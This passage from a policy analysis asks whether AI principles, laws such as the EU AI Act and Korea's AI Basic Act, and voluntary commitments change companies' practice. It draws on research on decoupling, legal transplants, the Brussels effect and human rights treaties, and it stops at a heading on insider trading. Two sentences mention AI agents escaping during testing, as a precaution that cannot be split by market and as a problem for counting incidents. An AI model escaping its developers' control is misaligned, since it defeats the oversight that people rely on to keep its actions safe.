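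The argument is that talk can lead to action, which is easier to defend than the claim that it usually does. A promise can also replace action by persuading critics to stop pressing for it. Whether a company feels bound by its promise probably depends on whether anyone keeps checking, and Meyer and Rowan expected decoupled organisations to discourage such checks.

Some organisations have started to follow rules they had previously adopted only for show, a change known as recoupling. Egels-Zandén (2014) studied four Chinese toy factories whose foreign customers had given them codes of conduct on working conditions. In 2004 the factories broke most of the rules he examined and hid the fact. By 2009 they had stopped most of these violations. A strength of the study is that it followed the same factories over time, but it covered only four, and their customers had a continuing interest in the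 results.

Tilcsik (2010) found that recoupling happened differently in a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency formally adopted a new system for allocating funds but at first kept allocating them the old way. To appear to comply, it hired people who understood the new system, many of whom believed in it. As they gained influence, the agency began to actually use the system. An AI company that hires ethics staff mainly to impress outsiders could likewise end up with staff who push it to follow its principles.

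The people affected by recoupling don't always welcome it. Hallett (2010) spent two years observing an American elementary school where a new principal enforced accountability rules that teachers had been free to ignore. The enforcement caused turmoil among the staff.

Sometimes the practice comes before the policy. Desai (2026) tested this on a national panel of US law enforcement agencies and found that they were more likely to adopt formal community policing policies when they already used the associated practices more often. The relationship was weaker for agencies that faced competing pressures. Policy predicts practice here only because of a selection effect, in which agencies wrote down what they were already doing. OpenAI's safety framework may be another example.

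These explanations imply different changes over time. Suppose a company promises to run a certain safety test before every release, and we know the share of releases for which it ran the test. The figures below are invented.

| Explanation | Year before the promise | One year after | Four years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise is ceremonial | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The promise gradually binds the company | 20% | 30% | 80% |
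| The promise describes existing practice | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A researcher who looked only one year after the promise could easily mistake a slowly changing company for one that would never change. Looking only after four years wouldn't show whether the promise had changed anything. Even with all three measurements, a rise from 20 to 80 percent might reflect a trend that also affected companies that had promised nothing, so the researcher would need to compare the company with those.

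Under Edelman's process, the company might stay at 20 percent throughout while regulators recorded full compliance, because they had come to accept a written testing policy as sufficient. A company can also close the gap without improving safety by weakening its promise, as several leading developers have done with their pledges to pause.

### Studies inside AI companies

Researchers have mostly studied decoupling in AI companies by interviewing the staff who are supposed to put the principles into practice. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom were working or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The study predates the Seoul commitments and the EU AI Act.

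Colleagues generally liked the idea of ethical AI and said they wanted to help, and few of the interviewees met open hostility. But the ethics staff had little authority to demand changes, and product managers controlled the time and money. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when there was little time left to fix anything before the launch.

Company targets made this worse. Managers judged teams on measures such as revenue and monthly users, while the benefits of preventing harm were hard to quantify. One intern's team was expected to prove that failing to restrain a product would cost the company more money than restraining it, but he never saw anyone do so. When another interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him whether the pass mark was 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no clear answer.

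Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Many interviewees felt that raising concerns put their careers at risk, and several thought the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalised groups.

One interview illustrates what Meyer and Rowan meant by avoiding inspection. A director at a large technology company said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

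But Ali and colleagues also heard of ethics staff who persuaded teams to make changes by finding sympathetic colleagues or by presenting fairness as a matter of product quality. Reviews worked better early in a product's design than late. These companies therefore followed their principles in some cases and not in others, often depending on who happened to be involved. This pattern doesn't fit the popular accusation of "ethics washing", in which companies use ethics purely for public relations, but it makes a given company's behaviour hard to predict.

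Ahlawat and colleagues reached similar conclusions from interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics. They found that staff made progress when they could point to regulation or product quality, and struggled to address concerns that involved neither. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics". The finding suggests that a law can affect practice before any regulator enforces it, by giving people inside a company a stronger argument.

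Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reviewed earlier research and found both kinds of decoupling. Some organisations adopted policies for responsible AI without carrying them out, and others carried them out without achieving their goals. Horneber concluded that AI practitioners could either advance or hinder these policies. Because the review draws on earlier studies of this sort, it organises their findings but does not independently confirm them.

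### Signs of progress

The most thorough survey of this research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), gives a more hopeful account. It covers 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have useful experience of the subject, but their employer has an interest in the findings.

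They found that responsible AI work had become more routine. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public scandal or acting on their own initiative. From 2023, more of them described established procedures, specialist jobs and regular use of testing tools. Some companies had begun to count good documentation towards employees' performance targets, which makes documentation rules harder to ignore than a statement of values on a website.

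More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, and about as many found that practitioners lacked expertise or training. In over 100, researchers complained that the available policies and tools were too general for the work. These problems were greatest at start-ups, which had less money and time.

Some of the findings look like symbolic compliance. A few studies of regulated fields such as finance and healthcare found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. They couldn't have learned much from this about whether the model was fair.

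Most of these studies interviewed different people at different companies, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress is real. As companies created specialist jobs, researchers could recruit more specialists, who are more likely to describe formal procedures. Practice could therefore appear to improve even if the typical team had changed nothing. Repeat interviews with the same people provide somewhat better evidence. Vaast, for example, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that the field was taking AI ethics more seriously. But this was their impression of a change in attitudes, which doesn't establish that companies were making different decisions.

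The findings also do not transfer easily to severe risks. The review's three main examples of progress are fairness testing, explaining a model's outputs and keeping documentation. A company could become much better at all three without improving, for example, its tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are a good way to find out how decoupling happens and whether it is deliberate. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. They found that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without coordinating across the firm, the response was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. A researcher with only the companies' policies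 and test records might have been unable to tell these cases apart.

Interviews are much less useful for finding out how common decoupling is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers had advised against it. People with the worst experiences might also be more eager to talk than others, or more afraid to. Suppose 20 of the 25 had said that managers regularly overruled them. If we knew nothing about the other 125, the true share among all 150 could be anything from 13 to 97 percent.

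Ethics staff also see only part of what happens. They may not know why a launch was delayed, and they have an interest in believing that their work needs more support. Executives have the opposite incentive. Researchers can reduce these problems by interviewing people on both sides and checking their accounts against internal records, which companies seldom share.

Because researchers usually promise anonymity, readers often can't connect an interview to a particular company's commitments. Ali and colleagues changed the names of the interviewees and their employers, so we can't use their study to check whether companies that signed a given set of principles behaved differently from those that didn't.

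The best way to find out whether a written rule changes decisions is to give it to some people and not to others. Researchers have rarely done this. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios that raised ethical problems. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, and gave a control group no such instruction. They found no effect on the participants' decisions.

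The experiment casts serious doubt on the idea that principles work simply because developers read them, but it can't rule out a small effect. If the 168 participants had been split evenly and had answered a single yes-or-no question, a true difference of 15 percentage points between the groups would have had only about an even chance of reaching statistical significance. Combining answers across scenarios would make the test more sensitive. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and people may behave worse under a real deadline.

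A code might still affect decisions in ways that this experiment couldn't detect. It could give a tester grounds to object to a launch, or give a manager a reason to listen. To test this, a company could require randomly chosen product teams to get approval from someone responsible for applying the code, then compare their releases with those of the other teams.

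## What happens when a rule is copied into another legal system?

Governments copy laws for some of the same reasons that companies copy each other's policies. A ministry that doesn't know how to regulate AI can start from a foreign statute, and a government may gain prestige from an AI act that nobody enforces. Since the 1970s, lawyers have disagreed about whether such legal transplants work, or are even possible.

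### Four views of legal borrowing

Alan Watson, a historian of Roman law, argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that rules are easy to move between legal systems and that borrowing was the main way law had changed in the Western world. Roman jurists worked out rules for a slave-owning empire, and European lawyers were still applying many of them in market economies well over a thousand years later. Watson inferred that a country's private law often has little connection with its particular needs. In his view, lawmakers borrow from whichever foreign system they know and admire, and they may understand very little about how a rule worked there.

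If Watson was right, EU wording should appear in AI laws all over the world, including in countries with few AI companies to regulate. That wording would show what the drafters had read, but little about conditions in their countries.

The labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund was more cautious. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), he compared some rules to a carburettor, which a mechanic can fit to another car, and others to a kidney, which a new body may reject. He thought the risk of rejection depended mainly on how much a rule relied on political institutions, including the constitution and organised interests such as trade unions. He cited as a warning the British Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which borrowed ideas from American labour law although British unions had a different relationship with employers and the courts. Most unions refused to cooperate, and Parliament repealed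 the Act in 1974.

Some rules in AI laws are easier to copy than others. A template for documenting a model can move between legal systems with little difficulty, but a power to order a model off the market needs a regulator that can withstand pressure from the developer and its allies in government. Kahn-Freund's view implies that documentation duties will spread more or less intact, while enforcement powers will be weakened or dropped.

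Pierre Legrand rejected the idea of legal transplants in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997). For Legrand, a rule consists of its words and the meaning lawyers give them, which comes from the lawyers' training, history and habits of thought. Lawmakers can import only the words. On this view, a Korean official and a German official who both had to decide whether a system had enough "human oversight" would be applying two different rules.

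This argument may be too strong, since lawyers from different countries apply the same treaties in broadly similar ways. A weaker version is easier to test. We could give regulators in several countries the same written rule and the same file on an AI system, and see whether they reach the same decision.

Gunther Teubner agreed that a rule's meaning changes when it is borrowed, but thought the rule also changes the system that receives it. In *Legal Irritants* (1998), he discussed "good faith", a principle of German contract law that a 1993 European directive brought into British consumer law. English courts had long resisted a general duty of good faith between contracting parties. Teubner expected British judges to develop the principle differently from German judges, because British companies mostly dealt with each other at arm's length while German companies relied more on long-term cooperation.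 A shared rule could therefore create new differences between countries.

If Teubner is right, early evidence is a poor guide to the effects of copied AI rules. A copied duty to audit AI systems might create a new profession of auditors in one country and many lawsuits in another, and both effects might take more than a few years to appear.

Watson and Legrand disagree partly because they mean different things by a rule. Watson mostly traced its words and ideas, while Legrand also included how people understand them. But both give reason to doubt that shared wording predicts shared practice, Watson because lawmakers copy rules without regard to local conditions, and Legrand because a rule's meaning doesn't carry over to the new legal system. Kahn-Freund's account is more useful for making predictions because it implies that the same text should have similar effects in two countries that give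 similar powers to similar bodies.

### Measuring the transplant effect

These scholars argued mainly from examples, but in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard looked for a general pattern across 49 countries. They separated countries that had developed their legal systems largely by themselves from those that had imported them, often under colonial rule.

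They then divided the importing countries by how receptive they had been. A country counted as receptive if its lawmakers had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, for instance because many had emigrated from the country where the law originated. The researchers measured an outcome they called legality, which combined five ratings of legal institutions: the effectiveness of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, the risk that the government would seize property, and the risk that it would break its contracts.

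Unreceptive importers had lower legality than receptive importers and countries with home-grown law. How a country had received its law mattered more than whether the law was originally English, French, German or Scandinavian, which many economists had thought decisive. Lower legality was associated with lower national income. The researchers' explanation for the lower legality was that people who don't understand a law or see no point in it bring few cases, so judges and lawyers get little chance to fix its faults.

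Deciding whether a country "adapted" its law in the nineteenth century takes judgement, and the researchers already knew which countries had good courts in the twentieth, which could have influenced their coding. The test of familiarity also favours places such as Australia and Canada, where British settlers brought their law with them. Those settlers also brought money, schooling and political rights, any of which might explain why the courts later worked well. The ratings came from firms that advise foreign investors, and these firms may have thought better of rich countries in general.

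The study also concerned whole legal systems, most of which had been in place for a century or more, so we can't use it to estimate how much weaker a single copied AI law is likely to be. But it does suggest asking whether lawmakers adapted the law and whether local officials and companies had used anything like it before.

### One duty in three laws

The EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and Brazil's AI bill all single out systems with serious consequences for people, such as those used in hiring or medical diagnosis, and call for an assessment of their risks.

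| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Brazil's bill, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" | "High-impact" | "High-risk" |
| What companies must do | Manage risks throughout the system's life and show that it meets the law's requirements before selling it | File a risk review; outside certification is optional | Carry out an "algorithmic impact assessment" |
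| Who enforces it | National market surveillance authorities | Ministry of Science and ICT | Sector regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | ₩30 million (about €21,000) | R$50 million per breach (about €8 million) |
| Status in December 2026 | Duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | In force since January 2026 | Awaiting a vote in the lower house |

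The Korean entries for the duty, the enforcer and the fine are based on an analysis by the think tank CEPA, which describes the law as borrowing the EU's language about risk without its heavy inspections before launch. This slightly overstates the difference. Almada and Radu point out in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) that most companies selling high-risk systems in the EU can also assess themselves instead of using an outside assessor.

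The penalties differ much more than the duties. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the largest EU fine would be €300 million, about 14,000 times the Korean maximum. A large company has little to fear from the Korean fine, but Korean officials can also order it to fix a system, which could cost it far more.

Korea's choice of enforcer fits Kahn-Freund's prediction. Korea assigned enforcement to a ministry that also promotes the industry, and CEPA notes that the Act comes with tax breaks and research funds meant to strengthen national AI companies. A similar duty to assess risks therefore operates in a different political setting.

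Korea's lawmakers clearly adapted the EU's approach, which should make the law work better, according to the transplant effect. But it can be hard to tell a change that suits local conditions from one that spares local companies some trouble. Koreans may follow their law more faithfully than they would have followed a copy of the EU's, and still do less about risk.

Brazil should be receptive for the other reason. Its data protection law took inspiration from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Crum notes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025), so its companies and data protection authority have already worked with European-style rules. Even so, its AI bill hasn't passed. The Senate approved it in late 2024, after industry had weakened some of the high-risk provisions. In June 2026, the president of the lower house said the text was still being prepared and depended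 on talks with the Senate, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the elections. There was no news of a vote by early December.

The EU has meanwhile delayed its own version. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery. South Korea's duty will have been in force for almost two years when the European duty that inspired it begins to apply.

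In the preamble to the amending law, EU lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that even now, enforcement can start in practice only where member states have set up their market surveillance authorities, which gained their powers in August. The EU wrote the AI Act, yet it has had the kinds of gap that scholars of legal transplants would expect in a country that had copied it.

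ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* stresses that the delay covers only the high-risk rules, so it doesn't affect the duties on general-purpose models. The same amendment also made the Act stricter by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2026 as the ban's starting date.

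In a sense, the AI Act was itself a transplant. Almada and Radu describe how its drafters applied the framework of EU product safety law to fundamental rights. Product safety regulators can treat risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, which works reasonably well for an exploding battery. It is much harder to quantify discrimination that barely affects any single person but adds up across thousands of decisions. Almada and Radu worry that other countries will copy this weakness along with the text, and that the EU will spread its law without the values the law was supposed to protect.

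### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Three laws are too few to show a general pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* provides the broadest evidence, covering the EU and 19 states, including France, Germany, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. The researchers chose jurisdictions that matter in world markets or politics but host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China.

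Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded 382 provisions from 101 documents, counting each relevant section separately, and 205 cases where a full search of an area found nothing. An AI model helped to extract about four-fifths of the records, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

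Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, so the two account for more than half. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, although two of them, France and Germany, are subject to EU law. Brazil has so many despite its stalled bill because it has put AI rules into criminal law, election law and the administration of its courts.

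A provision's wording is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. The researchers found 94 requirements phrased as things someone must do, but most were in documents that are not legally binding.

Evaluation is the area closest to testing before release. Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision on it, but only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Two-thirds of the 136 allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Most name a type of test without giving a benchmark or explaining what would count as failing. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

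According to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The detailed findings seem to contradict this, because they list Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a requirement. But under Article 30, companies need only make an effort to obtain testing and certification, and CEPA also treats certification as optional. The summary therefore seems more accurate, though Korea does impose binding duties to assess and manage risk.

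Korea and the EU are also the only two that decide which models to cover partly by how much computing went into training them, but they set different thresholds. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption. Korea's threshold is 10^26, and a model is covered only if it is also state of the art and meets a test of how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties but not Korea's.

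*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that the jurisdictions' provisions are similar in form but differ in legal force. Eleven jurisdictions have provisions in all four areas, and they use similar terms drawn from the same few international texts. They differ in who has to act and in the consequences for not acting. For example, 19 of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents specify no consequence for failing to report, and only three set both a deadline and a penalty.

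The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show convergence. The researchers acknowledge that they built their four areas partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers those areas best. Because they counted sections, a wordy document can contribute more provisions than a short, strict one.

The 22 percent figure probably understates the pressure on companies. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. "Guidance" means something different in Japan than in Australia, which fits Legrand's argument. The researchers learned this only by consulting experts, and they did not study whether anyone follows the rules.

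The closest copies of the EU's approach are still bills. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted laws that would put binding duties on developers, but none has passed one. A Chilean expert described the government's text as closely modelled on the AI Act, and said that academics, companies and campaign groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it either. Korea did pass a law, but it differs greatly from the EU's. With so few cases, this pattern could be chance, though Kahn-Freund would have expected it. A government can draft strict duties without upsetting anyone very powerful, but it meets resistance when it tries to enact them.

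### The Brussels effect

EU rules can also spread without much persuasion from the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies the idea to AI and distinguishes two forms. In the de jure Brussels effect, other governments adopt laws inspired by the EU's. In the de facto Brussels effect, companies apply EU rules to products they sell outside the EU, even where no local law requires it.

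Governments might copy an EU law because they think it is well made, because the EU promotes it in trade talks or international bodies, or because their companies already follow it and want local rivals to do the same. Brazil and California drew on the GDPR for their own laws, and companies such as Apple and Google extended its standards to their customers worldwide.

The de facto effect occurs only if the EU market is too valuable to abandon, the EU's rules are stricter than others, and its regulators have the expertise to write and enforce them. Demand must also hold up when compliance makes a product more expensive or less useful, and maintaining a separate version for Europe must be expensive, a condition that Bradford calls non-divisibility.

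Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that both effects were likely for parts of the AI Act. They expected governments with close trade ties to the EU to copy its high-risk rules, and thought the Act might become an international gold standard. So far, the de jure forecast looks too optimistic. CEPA found that Peru had passed laws resembling the Act, apparently without the means to enforce them, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The bills in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria suggest the EU's influence is somewhat wider, though it has led to more draft laws than enacted ones.

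CEPA suggests some reasons. The Act combines product safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a single law that even EU lawyers find hard to follow. It also imposes costs before a company has sold anything, which puts off governments that hope to attract AI companies. The postponement can't have helped, since a country that copied the high-risk rules today would be adopting them before the EU has tried them.

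Crum thinks the Brussels effect was the wrong model from the start. He prefers "experimentalist governance", in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch each other's results and borrow selectively. This describes Korea well, which took the idea of a computing threshold but chose its own number. However, the theory is hard to refute, because Crum accepts that such learning may lead governments to adopt the same policies or to keep different ones.

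### Can a company comply in Europe alone?

The de facto effect matters more for safety practice because it could change what developers do in countries that have no AI law. Whether it happens depends largely on whether companies can comply with each market's rules separately.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports two opposing arguments. One, from Christoph, is that companies can vary AI compliance by market in a way they could not with data protection. To satisfy the GDPR, companies rebuilt their personal data systems and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for everyone else. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and other customers whatever their own laws require. Running two levels of documentation is cheap because the expensive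 part, building the model, is already done.

Iradukunda argues that this doesn't apply to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not the products built on it, so a signatory that didn't want to apply them everywhere would have to customise the model for each market. That would be so expensive that the code becomes a worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it. Christoph partly concedes that the most advanced models may be an exception, if EU rules start requiring changes to the model early enough.

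The disagreement is easier to settle for particular measures than for AI compliance as a whole. A company will limit a measure to Europe if maintaining a separate European version costs less than applying the measure everywhere. The cost of applying it everywhere includes any sales the company loses because the product has become slower or less capable. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Cost of a separate European version | Cost of applying it everywhere | Cheaper choice |
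|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a fuller risk report | €1 million | €5 million | Europe only |
| Blocking dangerous answers with a filter | €3 million | €10 million | Europe only |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | €200 million | €20 million | Everywhere |

The first measure supports Christoph and the last supports Iradukunda. Removing material from the training data affects everything the model learns, so a company would have to train a second model to offer an unfiltered version in other markets. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", meaning that two versions of a product separate early in development, and they expected it to make companies apply EU rules more widely.

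Filters are a difficult case for Iradukunda. The EU code's examples of safety measures include filters on a model's inputs and outputs. These usually run alongside the model, so a company that offers the model over the internet could switch them on only for European users. It might run them everywhere anyway, particularly if they are cheap and a scandal abroad would be expensive, but then it would be protecting its reputation as much as obeying EU law.

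Testing falls somewhere in between. A developer that evaluates a model for the EU learns about the same model it sells in Kenya, so the findings apply in both markets. But the company can respond differently in each. If the test went badly, it could fix the model for everyone, or hold it back from Europe and release it elsewhere.

Some precautions can't be divided by market. A developer has only one set of model files to protect from thieves, and an AI agent that escapes during testing escapes before the company has sold it to anyone. If EU law makes a developer more careful about these risks, people everywhere benefit. Customers also have the least chance of observing these precautions, so it would be easy to mistake a written promise about them for a real Brussels effect.

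Even a strong de facto effect would mainly make each company behave the same way in different countries. It would raise the standards of companies that fell below the EU's minimum, but companies already above it could continue to exceed it by any margin. Because the code is voluntary, a developer can also decline to sign it and look for a cheaper way to obey the AI Act.

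## Did agreement on paper predict practice in other fields?

Most AI laws and commitments are only a few years old, so nobody can yet compare how adopters and non-adopters behave over a decade or more. Researchers have made such comparisons for older rules on human rights, financial markets, chemical pollution and privacy. In most of these fields, who checked compliance was a better predictor of behaviour than who had adopted the rule. But the human rights research also shows that a poor measure of behaviour can easily make a rule look useless or even harmful.

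### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties resemble AI principles in that few governments have a reason to enforce them. A country that breaks a trade agreement costs other countries money, and they may retaliate. But Hathaway (2002) points out in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* that a government that tortures its own citizens does not directly harm other states.

Hathaway compiled data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better ratings than those that hadn't, but many of the worst offenders had ratified too. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide had joined the Genocide Convention, compared with 47 percent of those with 64,000 to 128,000 recorded acts of genocide.

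The UN Convention Against Torture has an optional clause, Article 21, which lets other members file complaints against a country that accepts it. Hathaway's figures show that the governments of fairly democratic countries (those scoring at least 6 out of 10 for democracy) treated the clause differently from the convention itself.

| Torture rating | Ratified the convention | Accepted Article 21 |
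|---|---|---|
| 1 (least torture) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (most torture) | 51% | 2% |

Among these countries, ratifying the convention barely predicted how much a government tortured, but accepting Article 21 predicted it well, probably because governments that torture avoid procedures that could expose them. By the same reasoning, a developer's promise to admit outside inspectors may predict its safety practices better than a promise to be safe.

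Hathaway then tried to estimate what ratification added, by controlling for war, population, wealth, democracy and each country's rating in the previous year. Accepting Article 21 no longer made a significant difference, so the clause seems to have attracted governments that already tortured less, rather than changing their behavior. Ratifying the worldwide treaties usually made no significant difference either. The exceptions were genocide and torture, where ratifiers had worse records than expected, but each result was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

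Her explanation is that governments get credit for taking a position when nobody checks their conduct, so signing, which is easy, can relieve the pressure for difficult reforms. She also mentions two less damning possibilities. Governments with worse records may be more eager to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar conclusion about treaties using data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They rated each government from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression) and counted how many of six core UN treaties it had ratified. Each additional treaty was associated with slightly worse treatment of citizens, but governments behaved better where citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui estimated that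 links to 200 to 280 more organisations would offset the worse treatment associated with one treaty. The average country had links to 495.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises". A government can ratify a treaty for show, but campaigners can then use the treaty's standards to criticise that government. The link with organisations could partly reflect how open a society is, though the researchers controlled for democracy, income and trade. The harmful effect of treaties is less certain, because it weakened when they allowed for changes over time that affected all countries.

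### The changing standard of accountability

Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that these researchers relied heavily on misleading ratings, which were based on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. Over the years, the people who wrote these reports looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse. Fariss calls this the changing standard of accountability. A country could therefore improve without getting a better rating.

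State agents in Guatemala often made opponents disappear in the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty International did not document this until 1976. In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously considered less serious.

More thorough monitoring can make a treaty look harmful. Suppose a government tortures 100 people in 1985, and monitors find out about 20 of them. The government then ratifies the torture convention. In 2005 it tortures 50 people, and monitors, who now have more staff and better contacts, find out about 30. The number of victims has halved, but a researcher who compared the recorded cases would see a 50% increase and might conclude that ratification had made things worse.

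Fariss built a statistical model that treats a country's true respect for rights as unobserved and each published rating as an imperfect measure of it. The model allowed the standard behind the report-based ratings to become stricter or more lenient from year to year. It used five records of mass killings, executions and similar events as fixed reference points, because researchers keep updating those records as new evidence emerges.

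After this correction, average respect for human rights improved over time, and the link between ratifying the torture convention and respecting rights changed from negative to positive. The positive estimate was only weakly significant (p < 0.098), but it clearly differed from the uncorrected one (p < 0.004). Fariss acknowledged that the comparison was not designed to show causation, so governments that respected rights may simply have been more likely to ratify. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss, 2017) also found a positive link for human rights treaties more generally.

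The main objection is that the correction depends too heavily on mass killings. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and Fariss's model produced the same improving trend. When they changed the model to let every kind of abuse have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. This is a serious problem because governments could commit fewer massacres while torturing as many prisoners as before. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, stood by the original finding.

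Arnon, Haschke and Park (2022), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, used a different test of whether standards had become stricter. They trained several versions of a program, each on ten years of reports, to predict a country's rating from the text of its annual report. They then used each version to rate reports from 2012 to 2016. The versions trained on older reports were less accurate and tended to be too lenient, which suggests that standards had tightened. The change appeared mainly in ratings of torture and political imprisonment, and there was little change for killings and disappearances.

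Arnon and colleagues also checked whether the academics who turn reports into ratings had become stricter. They removed the dates from reports on 2005 and had a new team rate them in 2016. More than two-thirds received the same rating as before, and on average the new ratings were no harsher. The shift therefore probably came from the organisations writing the reports, although the experiment could not rule out that raters had become stricter before 2006.

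Fariss was probably right that the usual ratings hide some improvement, but how much is unclear. We therefore can't be confident that human rights treaties do harm, or that they help.

Counts of AI incidents will have the same problem. A developer that watches its agents closely will discover more escapes than one that doesn't. If signing a commitment leads companies to monitor their models better, signers could report more incidents because they are keeping their promise.

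### Treaties as tools for people at home

Even if treaties make little difference on average, they may work in some countries. Beth Simmons argued this in a 2009 book, which she revisits in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2012). She agrees with sceptics that foreign governments have little interest in enforcing human rights elsewhere, but argues that a country's own citizens have the most at stake and can cite a treaty in court or in a political campaign.

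Simmons expected citizens to mobilise only if they had both a motive and a chance of success. In stable democracies, people already have most of the rights in a treaty, so they have less reason to mobilise. In stable autocracies, they have plenty of reason but little chance of success. She therefore expected treaties to matter most in countries between the two, where the political system is changing.

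Simmons's statistical results fit this prediction, and she added case studies of campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia. She also cites research by Dancy and Sikkink, who found that countries with specific treaty commitments had more domestic human rights prosecutions. She accepts that no single statistic or story proves the case. Hathaway's results fit less well, since they show signs of a benefit in full democracies, where Simmons would expect a smaller one.

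If Simmons is right, the effect of an AI commitment depends on who can use it against the company that made it. Even a vague promise might affect what a company does if employees can use it to object to a launch or customers can sue over it. A promise that only distant governments care about is more likely to have no practical effect.

### Laws against insider trading

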